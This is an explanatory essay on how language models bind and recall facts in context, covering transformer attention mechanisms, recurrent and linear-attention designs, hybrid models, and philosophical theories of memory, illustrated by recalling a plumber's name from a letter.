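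Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question such as "What does Tim love?" They distinguish three ways a model could find "tea":

- The *positional* mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and returns the item from the fourth pair.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the item that goes with "Tim".
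- The *reflexive* mechanism first retrieves a pointer to "tea" itself, then uses the pointer to find that token.

The third solves the problem with Yuki. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't search for a "Tim" vector that mentions tea, because "Tim" comes before "tea". But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim", so the model can find "tea" and follow the pointer back to the name.

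All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers had to make them disagree. They ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at the last token of this run into the original run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The result depends on what that vector contains:

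| What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair containing Ann | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers. The position signal was blurred there, so it often favoured a neighbouring group. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave sharper signals. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first.

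Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on *i_P*, the group that the position signal indicates. Its width *σ* is greatest for the middle groups. The other two terms add a bonus only to *i_L* and *i_R*, the groups that the lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The weights *w* come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

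The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. These figures are for one model on one task, but the general pattern appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A separate test checked that the reflexive signal is a pointer and not the answer itself. The researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the original. When they copied the vector just before the answer was retrieved, the model didn't answer "cod". This is expected if the vector contained a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then the vector contained the answer.

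Binding also became less reliable in longer texts. As the researchers added more filler between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the position signal became blurrier, especially for groups in the first half. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

### Following a pointer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced binding through the layers of much larger models, including Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes her container holds.

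The model tags each character, container and drink with an *ordering ID*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. It then uses these tags in two steps, which Prakash and colleagues call *lookbacks*:

1. The vector at "coffee" holds the tags "second character" and "second container", along with the drink's own tag, "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model brings copies of their tags to the last token. They match the tags at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".
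2. The model then uses "second drink" to find the matching token, and retrieves "coffee".

In each step, one copy of a tag sits beside the information to be retrieved and acts as an *address*. Another copy goes where the information is needed and acts as a *pointer*. This is still ordinary attention, with the pointer forming the query and the address forming the key, but in the first step the model retrieves only a tag, which it uses to locate what to retrieve next.

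The researchers tested this with a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her container with tea. They copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original run. Copying it at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". "Beer" isn't the right answer to either story, so the copied vector can't have contained a drink. It must have contained something like "first drink", which means tea in the second story but beer in the original. Copying the vector after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because the vector now contained the word itself.

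This is unusually direct evidence of a pointer, but Prakash and colleagues used only 80 stories at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each story also had only two characters. Ordering tags work well with two, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that a model would also need other mechanisms for a story with 20 characters.

### Tagging first, reading later

Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model might learn to do this. While it processes a story, it has no information about what the user will ask. It can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can attach tags that make many facts easy to find.

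In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) propose that in-context retrieval in general is a *write-then-read* process. In the first stage, heads apply the same rule at every position, such as "record the previous token" or "mark repeated words". In the second, other heads use some of those records, depending on what the current token requires. The induction circuit fits this description because the previous-token head writes and the induction head reads. The name circuit also fits, with duplicate-token heads as writers and name movers as readers.

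Their evidence is a ranking of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They averaged each head's attention between different kinds of token over about two million tokens of web text, and used these averages to predict what the head would add to the residual stream. A head ranked high if its typical output differed from the prediction. Three induction heads and five name movers, including backups, were in the top 20, while the previous-token and duplicate-token heads were near the bottom.

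That is what we would expect from the proposal, but Adler and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and the ranking supports it only loosely. A previous-token head is hard to predict in any single text, but it ranks low because the errors cancel out when its output is averaged over many texts. The three highest-ranked heads are also early heads that write information about position, which looks more like tagging than reading.

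The mask provides a stronger argument for at least part of the account. If the question comes after the letter, the model must add any tags at the letter's positions before it reads the question, and can select among them only afterwards. This argument doesn't show that every tag comes from a fixed rule, and it doesn't apply if the user asks about the plumber before pasting in the letter, since the model can then use the question as it processes each line.

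## How do models with a fixed-size state recall, and what do they lose?

A transformer's cache keeps an entry for every earlier token, so the model can do most of the selecting after the question about the plumber arrives. A recurrent model has only its fixed-size state, so it can't recall the plumber's name unless that state still holds the name in a usable form when the question comes.

### Many pairs in one matrix

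*Linear attention* is the simplest of these designs and uses the same queries, keys and values as ordinary attention. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that a transformer becomes a recurrent network once a simpler scoring function replaces the softmax. Such a model doesn't have to keep each key and value separately. It adds them all into one matrix, *S*, and multiplies that matrix by a query *q* to read from it:

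$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{T},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

The term *vkᵀ* is a grid of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The original version also divided the output by a running total, but later models omit this step, as Irie and Gershman (2025) note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

Suppose that keys have only two entries, so that *S* has two columns, and that the letter names three people:

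- Ilse, the plumber, has the key (1, 0) and the value *v*₁.
- Omar, the electrician, has the key (0, 1) and the value *v*₂.
- Greta, the tiler, has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value *v*₃.

The first pair puts *v*₁ in the first column, and the second puts *v*₂ in the second column. Recall is perfect so far, because the query (1, 0) returns the first column and (0, 1) returns the second. The third pair adds 0.6*v*₃ to the first column and 0.8*v*₃ to the second. The query (1, 0) now returns *v*₁ + 0.6*v*₃, which is Ilse mixed with Greta.

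The forgetting here comes from interference between stored values. The matrix has two columns and now contains three values, so no query can return *v*₁ on its own any more. The value for Ilse hasn't faded with time, and the mixture would be the same if Greta had appeared a thousand tokens later.

Two keys don't interfere if they are at right angles, meaning their dot product is zero. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that at most *d* keys with *d* entries can all be at right angles to each other. A head with 256-entry keys could therefore store at most 256 pairs without interference, but the letter has at least 2,000 tokens.

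A model can still answer correctly from a mixture. If the three value vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the output for the plumber matches Ilse with a strength of 1 and Greta with a strength of 0.6, so later layers can still pick Ilse. Errors arise when many small overlaps add up.

### Fading and overwriting

One way to make room is a *gate*, a number *α* between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole state before each new write:

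$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{T}$$

Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent design, works roughly this way. It computes *α* from the input, so it can keep nearly everything at one token and clear the state at another. Small differences in *α* compound over a long text. If *α* were 0.999 at every token, about 14% of an entry would be left after 2,000 tokens, compared with about two billionths if it were 0.99. Every pair also shrinks by the same factor, so the model can't drop one and keep the rest, a drawback that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) describe in *Gated Delta Networks*.

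The *delta rule* is more selective. Before writing a new value, the model reads what the state already returns for that key and subtracts it:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

The write strength *β* is between 0 and 1. With a key of length 1, a strength of 1 replaces the old value completely. Suppose the letter later says that Vera Lund took over as plumber, and the model writes her name under the key (1, 0). Plain addition would leave a mixture of Ilse and Vera there, whereas the delta rule with a strength of 1 would leave only Vera.

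It does less well with Greta. When her pair arrives, the state already returns 0.6*v*₁ + 0.8*v*₂ for her key, even though nothing was stored under it. A full delta-rule write subtracts that mixture, which damages the other two entries:

| Query | After plain addition | After a full delta-rule write |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber (1, 0) | *v*₁ + 0.6*v*₃ | 0.64*v*₁ − 0.48*v*₂ + 0.6*v*₃ |
| Electrician (0, 1) | *v*₂ + 0.8*v*₃ | −0.48*v*₁ + 0.36*v*₂ + 0.8*v*₃ |
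| Tiler (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6*v*₁ + 0.8*v*₂ + *v*₃ | *v*₃ |

The newest entry is now exact, but the question about the electrician gets the wrong answer because Greta's value outweighs Omar's by 0.8 to 0.36. Plain addition would have got all three right, as would a delta-rule write with a strength of 0.5. The delta rule helps when a key comes back with a new value, but it can cause errors when a new key only resembles old ones.

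Gated DeltaNet, the design that Yang and colleagues propose, uses both methods:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{T}\right)+\beta_tv_tk_t^{T}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When *α* is close to 1 this is the delta rule, and when *α* is close to 0 it clears the state. Yang and colleagues compared models with 1.3 billion parameters on tests that hide one item in a longer text. These are the percentages they recalled at about 4,000 tokens:

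| Hidden item | DeltaNet (delta rule only) | Mamba-2 (gate only) | Gated DeltaNet (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| Number | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet's uneven results fit Yang and colleagues' view that it can't clear out irrelevant material quickly enough. The combination is clearly better overall, but its score for the hidden number fell to 29.6% at about 8,000 tokens.

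### What the softmax adds

Without the softmax, a full cache would give exactly the same result as the matrix. If the cache kept the three pairs separate, their scores for the query (1, 0) would be 1, 0 and 0.6, and adding up the values weighted by those scores would again give *v*₁ + 0.6*v*₃. Irie and Gershman conclude that without a function like the softmax, an endlessly growing cache is no more powerful than a fixed-size matrix.

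The softmax helps because it exaggerates differences between scores. If the query is ten times as long, the scores become 10, 0 and 6, and the softmax gives about 98% of the weight to Ilse and 2% to Greta. With the same query, linear attention returns 10*v*₁ + 6*v*₃, which is the same mixture as before at a larger scale. Sharpening the result would require a separate score for each pair, which the model can't compute once it has added the pairs together.

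### A limit that no update rule can avoid

A state of *b* bits can take at most 2*ᵇ* different forms. If there are more possible texts than that, at least two of them must leave the model in the same state. The model will then produce the same copy for both, so at least one copy will be wrong.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a bound. For random strings of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*, the share of strings that a model with a *b*-bit state fails to copy is at least

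$$1-\frac{2^{b}}{D^{L}}$$

A model with a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible states, but there are 4,096 possible strings of 12 coin flips, so the model can copy at most a quarter of the strings. Adding weights doesn't raise this limit, because the weights are the same for every string.

The bound applies to exact copies of random text. English is partly predictable, so a page of it takes fewer bits to store than a page of random tokens. A model that answers questions also doesn't need to keep every word. But if the questions come after the text, the state has to contain every fact that someone might ask about.

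A fixed-size state can also hold many tokens. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Real states can be larger, so a model might fail to recall a token long before its state is full.

### Experiments on copying

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba models and an LSTM to copy random strings of letters. Mamba is the 2023 predecessor of Mamba-2, and an LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network. The transformers and Mamba models had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM was smaller. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters with about a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent model needed.

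They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them copied perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The transformers got worse gradually, and one with a specially designed way of handling positions was still almost perfect at 1,000.

That transformer seemed to copy by finding where the last few letters had appeared earlier and continuing from there, as an induction head does. When the researchers put the same run of letters in a string twice, accuracy changed little for runs of up to four letters but dropped for runs of five or more.

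The order of the input also made a large difference. In another task, the models were given a string and a short piece of it, and had to produce what followed that piece in the string. When the piece came after the string, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 tokens still did well on strings of 100, while the recurrent models did poorly beyond the lengths they had trained on. When the piece came first, the recurrent models were perfect on strings longer than those in training and beat two of the transformer variants, because the state only has to hold the piece until a match turns up. A recurrent model should therefore find the plumber's name more easily if the user asks for it before pasting in the letter.

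Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers. Both had trained on the same text, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting it. The researchers gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Mamba also had more trouble copying ordinary text when the researchers shuffled its words, which makes the text harder to compress. Even the largest Mamba failed on every shuffled string of 300 tokens.

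The counting limit doesn't explain all of this. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. Jelassi and colleagues accept that the larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy, and attribute the difference to the transformer's design, which makes copying easier to learn.

### Recalling many pairs

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how often weak recall matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and others used *gated convolutions*, which combine earlier tokens using fixed weights that depend on how far back each token is. One of the gated-convolution models, RWKV, is also a recurrent network.

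The researchers picked out tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice", and left out pairs that were common in training. The selected tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between the gated convolutions and attention. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model 20 times its size.

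This was surprising, because gated convolutions had already passed an artificial recall test. That test asked for one item per text, always at the same place, from a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues replaced it with *multi-query associative recall*, in which a model sees a list such as

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and must then give the partners of A, C, F, E and B, which are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Their version had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens.

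Two-layer attention models solved the task at every sequence length with vectors of only 64 numbers. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the convolutions' fixed patterns, which can cover only some of the distances between a token and its earlier match, while those distances vary from text to text. This weakness differs from running out of room in the state, and it doesn't apply in the same way to designs such as Mamba, whose updates depend on the input.

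### Too little room or poor training?

Some of the reported weakness of recurrent models may come from how researchers trained them. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) repeated both kinds of experiment in more than 3,000 training runs. They paid particular attention to the *learning rate*, which sets how much the weights change at each training step.

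Attention models solved associative recall across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most rates and close to perfect in a narrow window that earlier experiments could easily have missed. With a suitable rate, Mamba could recall from sequences much longer than its vectors. In one test, a one-layer Mamba with vectors of 64 numbers solved sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. Hyena, a gated convolution, needed vectors of 1,024 numbers for the same task. The 16 pairs contain only 416 bits, so Hyena can't have needed that width just to store them.

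The network's shape also mattered. On the copying task, a Mamba with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers got 16% of strings right. A Mamba with the same number of parameters but 12 layers and vectors of 1,408 numbers got them all right. Each layer's state grows with the width of the vectors, not with the number of layers.

The one-layer transformers scored 2% on associative recall, much worse than the one-layer Mambas, and making them wider didn't help. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, the score rose to 99%. Applying the convolution to the keys alone worked just as well. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that blending each token's key with the previous token's key lets a one-layer model use earlier text.

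Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and recurrent models differ mainly in how easily they train, and much less in what they can represent. Their results support this for the two tasks and the text lengths they tested, but it can't be true in general, because the counting limit applies to any fixed-size state once the text is long enough. They also used only artificial data. It is unclear whether better training would have helped the pretrained Mamba models on the phone-book task.

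Of the recurrent designs tested, only DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates as well as attention did. Gates may cause the instability in Mamba and Mamba-2, because a gate that shrinks an early token's effect on the output also shrinks the signal that would teach the model to use that token. If so, the gates that help a model clear its state also make it harder to train.

### Gathering and aggregating

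Large recurrent models learn to retrieve, and they seem to do it in much the same way as transformers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with two Mamba-type models of similar size on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The model has to reply with the letter of the right option, so it must identify the right answer and also find the letter beside it.

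Two kinds of head do this:

1. A *gather head* collects the contents of each option at the last token of its line.
2. An *aggregate head*, in a later layer, compares these four summaries from the end of the prompt and brings over the best match.

Recurrent models have no attention weights, but researchers can calculate comparable weights for them. In linear attention, for example, the output is a weighted sum of all earlier values. Each weight is the dot product of the current query and the earlier token's key, reduced by any gates applied since that token. The weight shows how much that token contributes to the output.

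Bick and colleagues removed as many of Llama's last layers as they could without hurting its MMLU score. The smaller model still scored 66%, although it was much worse at tests of knowledge. Disabling a single gather or aggregate head then reduced its score to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The effect was milder in the complete model, presumably because other heads could partly compensate. Given a list of 20 words and numbers, the complete model found the right number 85.6% of the time. This fell to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

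To test whether the two-step account was enough, they then cut down all three models in this way, kept only the suspected heads in the last two layers, and allowed those heads to use only the connections the account requires. All three models were as accurate on MMLU as before.

The recurrent models did the second step less precisely, because their aggregate heads picked up neighbouring tokens along with the summary tokens. As a result, they needed more of these heads. One aggregate head was enough for the reduced Llama to keep 98% of its MMLU score, while the reduced Mamba-2 model needed two to keep 95% and the Mamba-1 model needed four to keep 86%.

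A few attention heads can account for much of the problem. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The resulting model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most made little difference or did harm, but the layer with the main aggregate heads raised the MMLU score to 50%. Two heads from that layer were enough to produce the whole gain.

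Other recurrent models may not retrieve this way. Bick and colleagues mention that another team found different methods in transformers and recurrent models with up to three layers, trained on artificial tasks.

### Models that combine both designs

If a few heads account for most of the difference, a model might need attention in only a few layers. Arora and colleagues had already found signs of this in 2023. A gated-convolution model with about 350 million parameters and three attention layers predicted text better than a transformer of similar size. In another version, those layers used attention only at tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. This closed 85% of the gap on repeated pairs, while attention at random tokens closed none.

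Larger hybrid models followed, including Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. To find out which type of layer handles recall, Bick and colleagues stopped nine selected attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the last position of the prompt and left the Mamba-2 layers unchanged. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

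In Zamba2, attention does most of the final lookup, and the Mamba-2 layers can't immediately replace it. Those layers may well help gather the information that the attention heads then read. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the researchers deliberately left that step intact.

The Qwen models described earlier have a similar design, mixing Gated DeltaNet layers with global attention. Their attention layers plausibly do most of the exact recall too, but an ablation of Zamba2 can't establish that. Gated DeltaNet can overwrite individual entries, which Mamba-2 can't, so the recurrent layers in the Qwen models may do more of the recall than those in Zamba2.

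### A state that learns

The delta rule can also be read as a form of training. Treat the matrix *S* as a tiny network that should return the value *v* when given the key *k*. Its error on that pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Sk-v\rVert^2$$

The usual way to train a network is *gradient descent*, which changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For this error, one step of size *β* is

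$$S\leftarrow S-\beta\,(Sk-v)\,k^{T}$$

This is the delta rule. Each token is a training example, and the state is a set of weights that the model trains as it processes the text. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to work from the early 1990s, in which a network with "slow" weights learns to set the "fast" weights of another. The slow weights are the model's ordinary weights.

*Test-time training* takes this literally and updates weights by gradient descent while the model is in use. The network that holds the context can also be larger than one matrix. *Titans* (2025) describes a model with three parts:

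- attention over a limited window, for recent text;
- a *neural memory*, a network of several layers whose weights change as the model reads, for older text;
- a set of fixed weights that hold general knowledge about the task.

The neural memory changes most when an input is surprising, meaning here that it produces a large gradient. If the memory already returns "Ilse" for the plumber, another mention of her as the plumber barely changes it. If the letter instead names Vera, the error is large and the memory changes much more.

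Surprise is an imperfect guide to what a model will need later. The name "Ilse Brandt" may be surprising and the words about the leaking pipes unsurprising, but a later question may depend on both. *ATLAS* (2025) criticises most earlier designs for updating their memory on the current token alone, and instead fits the memory to a whole window of text. The evidence on how well *Titans* works also calls for some caution, because *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

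These models make it hard to separate using the context from learning, because the same numbers are both a record of the text and the weights of a network. But swapping "Ilse Brandt" for "Vera Lund" in the letter still shows whether the answer came from the context, even if the model held it in weights. *ATLAS* uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because typically nothing carries over to a new text once the software clears the memory. If the software kept those weights for the next conversation, the model could name the plumber without the letter in its context.

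## What do theories of memory require?

Researchers can trace how a model finds "Ilse Brandt" in the letter and still disagree about whether it remembers her name, because they disagree about what remembering is. Some definitions require only that information last in a usable form. Others require a past experience, a record left by that experience, or a feeling of going back to it.

### Carrying information forward in time

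The least demanding definitions concern what memory does. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King treat memory as whatever carries information forward in time in a form that later computation can use. Their model is computer memory, where a program writes a number to an address and reads it back later.

This definition requires only that the information remain available in usable form, not that the system have experience or awareness. The key-value cache meets it, and so does a recurrent state for as long as later layers can still extract the plumber's name from the other information mixed into that state.

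If the letter and the question arrive together, the model looks up the information behind "Ilse" before prefill ends, so that information is held for almost no time, even though it comes from 2,000 words earlier in the text. Retention over time is clearer if the user sends the letter first and asks about the plumber an hour later. If the software has kept the cache, the cache holds the name for that hour.

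Some definitions are wider still. The biologist Richard Semon coined the word *engram* for a memory trace, by which he meant the enduring changes that a stimulus leaves in an organism, as Chauvet recounts in *Memory GAPS* (2024). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Memory* (2017), any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies that results from its experience potentially counts as memory in the broadest sense. Processing the letter changes what the model tends to answer, and that change probably qualifies, although it lasts only as long as the letter stays in the context. But a definition this broad covers both riding a bicycle and knowing a telephone number, so two cases that fit it may have little in common.

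### Working, semantic and episodic memory

Psychologists divide memory into kinds, and a model might have some of them without the others. *Working memory* is the ability to manipulate a limited number of items in a conscious workspace. Developers often compare a model's context to working memory, and both hold material that is immediately available for the current task. But some contexts hold a million tokens, far more than the limited number of items in that definition, and nobody has shown that a context is a conscious workspace. An older scheme defines short-term memory by its duration, up to about thirty seconds. This definition doesn't fit a model's context well either, because a cache entry lasts as long as the software keeps it.

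*Semantic memory* is memory for facts, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. *Episodic memory* is memory for events in one's own past, such as speaking at a conference there. A memory about one's own past can still be semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who visited the CN Tower as a child but knows this only because their parents told them. Similarly, even a human reader who perfectly recalled the plumber's name from the letter would have only a semantic memory, unless they also recalled reading the letter.

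The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972, first defined it as memory for what happened, where and when. He later put more weight on *autonoetic consciousness*, a sense of travelling back in time to re-experience the event. Some researchers who study animals keep to the earlier definition because they cannot observe what an animal feels, and they call what they find "episodic-like" memory.

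Researchers could test a model in the same way, by asking what the user said, when in the conversation, and in what order. The later definition, which requires a feeling of pastness, is much harder to apply. Nothing in the attention formula corresponds to such a feeling, but nothing in a description of neurons obviously does either. A model may write "I remember you mentioned a plumber", but training on human text makes that sentence likely whether or not any experience goes with it.

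The psychologist Stanley Klein goes further and argues that only states with this feeling of pastness are memories. *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) discusses one of his cases, a patient known as RB, who could retrieve information from his past experiences but had no sense that the memories were his. On Klein's view, RB was incapable of genuine memory, and a model that produces "Ilse Brandt" without this feeling doesn't remember the name either, however reliable it is.

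Klein's view also implies that knowing the capital of Hungary isn't memory. Michaelian and Robins suggest that his view confuses what makes a memory episodic with what makes it a memory. Cases like RB's may even be evidence that a person can remember an event without the usual feeling. The dispute is partly about the word "memory", but it matters in practice for models because, if Klein is right, no measurement of accuracy could show that a model remembers.

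*Priming* is probably the kind of memory that most easily fits a language model. In priming, earlier exposure to something changes a person's response to something related. People recognize "Toronto" more quickly after seeing "CN Tower" than after seeing "Colosseum", and this needs no conscious recollection. An induction head that makes "Brandt" more likely after "Ilse" has a similar effect. Priming in people is quite different from answering a question about the past, but the two are harder to distinguish in a language model because it produces every answer by making some tokens more likely than others.

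### A past experience and its trace

Among philosophers, the most influential account has been the *causal theory* that C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in *Remembering* (1966). Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out its three conditions. If someone remembers a thing, then:

1. They represent it now, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. They observed it in the past or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was theirs.
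3. Their experience of it helped to produce a state in them, or a series of states, that in turn helped to produce the present representation.

The lasting state in the third condition is the *memory trace*.

The answer "Ilse Brandt" meets the first condition only if it represents the right past thing. The best candidate is the name as it appeared in the letter. It can't be the repair of the pipes, because the model didn't observe the repair, and neither would a human reader of the letter. The second condition then depends on whether processing tokens counts as observing them. If observation requires consciousness, the model may not meet this condition, whatever its cache contains. If registering the input is enough, whether the answer counts as memory depends on the third condition.

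The causal condition excludes accounts that are accurate only by luck. Michaelian and Robins imagine a man, Roger, who sees a magic show, loses all memory of it in an accident, and later makes up a story that happens to match it perfectly. His story is accurate, but the show didn't cause it. Similarly, if a model guessed "Ilse Brandt" from its weights, the letter wouldn't have caused its answer. Changing the name in the letter would reveal this, because the model would still answer "Ilse Brandt".

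Martin and Deutscher also require each trace to be a distinct state with its own content, since otherwise nobody could say which past event a representation came from. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, calls such traces "monogamous", because each allows a person to remember exactly one event. Many scientists now think human traces are "promiscuous", meaning that several experiences shape each trace and each trace helps a person recall several events.

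By this standard, a transformer's cache may be closer to Martin and Deutscher's idea of memory than a human brain is. The cache has a separate entry for each token, and researchers can identify the one a head used, although entries in later layers also contain information from earlier tokens. The recurrent state, by contrast, mixed Ilse's value with Greta's. The philosopher Sarah Robins has argued that if traces blend like this, the causal theory can't single out one event as the one remembered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a possible reply, that blended storage can still produce a distinct representation at retrieval. Later layers would do something like this if they recovered Ilse's value from the mixture.

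A memory trace doesn't have to be inside the body. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who each receive a metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. The box is the means by which they remember, not something they question for information. Sutton and Windhorst compare it to a notebook that someone with early Alzheimer's uses automatically. So having a cache that is separate from its weights, or even on another machine, shouldn't count against a model.

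### Relearning and strict prompting

A causal link to the past event isn't enough for memory, though. In one of Martin and Deutscher's cases, Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what happened. Kent later describes the first accident accurately, having forgotten that Gray told him about it. The first accident helped cause this description, by way of Gray, but Kent has *relearned* what happened, and his description doesn't draw on anything the accident itself left in him.

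*Strict prompting*, in which someone is given the whole content again and returns no more than that, fails for a similar reason. In another of their cases, a student uses a hot needle to write on his palm what he read in a chemistry book, then feels the marks during the exam. The causal chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember what he read, because the marks supply all of it.

Most prompting is compatible with remembering. Sutton and Windhorst quote an older couple trying to recall a show from their honeymoon some fifty years before. One mentions that John Hanson was in it, which helps the other remember the title, *Desert Song*, even though the prompt didn't contain it.

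Martin and Deutscher require that the trace left by the original experience help produce what the person recounts in the particular circumstances in which they are prompted. The amount of information in the prompt isn't decisive. Someone who hears the whole story again may still be remembering if their own trace also contributes to what they recount. On this view, a cause can contribute to a result even if something else would have produced the same result without it.

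The trace must also contain what the person recalls. Suppose a hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger so suggestible that he later accepts whatever his friend Lane tells him about the show. The show has affected his later account through a lasting change in him, but that change didn't supply the details. Similarly, if the letter began with an instruction to agree with the user, and the user then said that the plumber was called Ilse, the letter would affect the model's answer without supplying the name.

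Martin and Deutscher required the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, like the groove of a record. In *Memory*, Deutscher (2017) describes the underlying idea that we remember only to the extent that we retain such an analogue, and otherwise imagine or infer. Most philosophers now consider this too specific and require only a trace of some kind. A model can meet this weaker requirement more easily, because a value vector need not resemble the name "Ilse" as long as later layers can use it to produce the name.

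The question "Who is the plumber?" is an ordinary prompt because it doesn't contain the plumber's name, but the letter that does is still part of the model's input when it answers. Whether the answer counts as memory under the causal theory therefore depends on whether the letter is treated as the past experience or as a prompt that contains the whole answer. This is hardest to settle when the software resends the entire transcript at each turn.

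Tracing the causes of in-context recall in more detail may not settle whether it counts as memory. Sven Bernecker's defense of the causal theory requires an unbroken chain of traces between experience and recall. Robins (2016), in *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory*, replies that this requirement fails to exclude relearning and wrongly rules out prompting. Both are causal relations, she argues, and only an account of remembering can explain which causal relations count. The same difficulty arises with transformers, where researchers can follow a name from layer to layer and still not know which steps would make the process remembering.

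### Remembering without a trace of the event

Research on human memory has made the idea of stored content less secure. People who see part of a scene often remember more of it than they saw, and brain imaging has revealed close links between remembering the past and imagining the future. The *simulation theory*, which Kourken Michaelian has developed in most detail, treats remembering as a form of imagining. In the version that Andonovski and Michaelian set out in *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, someone remembers an episode if and only if:

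1. They now have a representation of it.
2. A properly functioning "episodic construction system" produced that representation, with the aim of representing an episode from their personal past.

A system functions properly if it tends to produce accurate representations under normal conditions. It may draw on traces, but these needn't come from the remembered event. Relearning is then no longer clearly excluded from remembering. Langland-Hassan notes that Michaelian at first struggled to separate the two but now thinks there is no need to.

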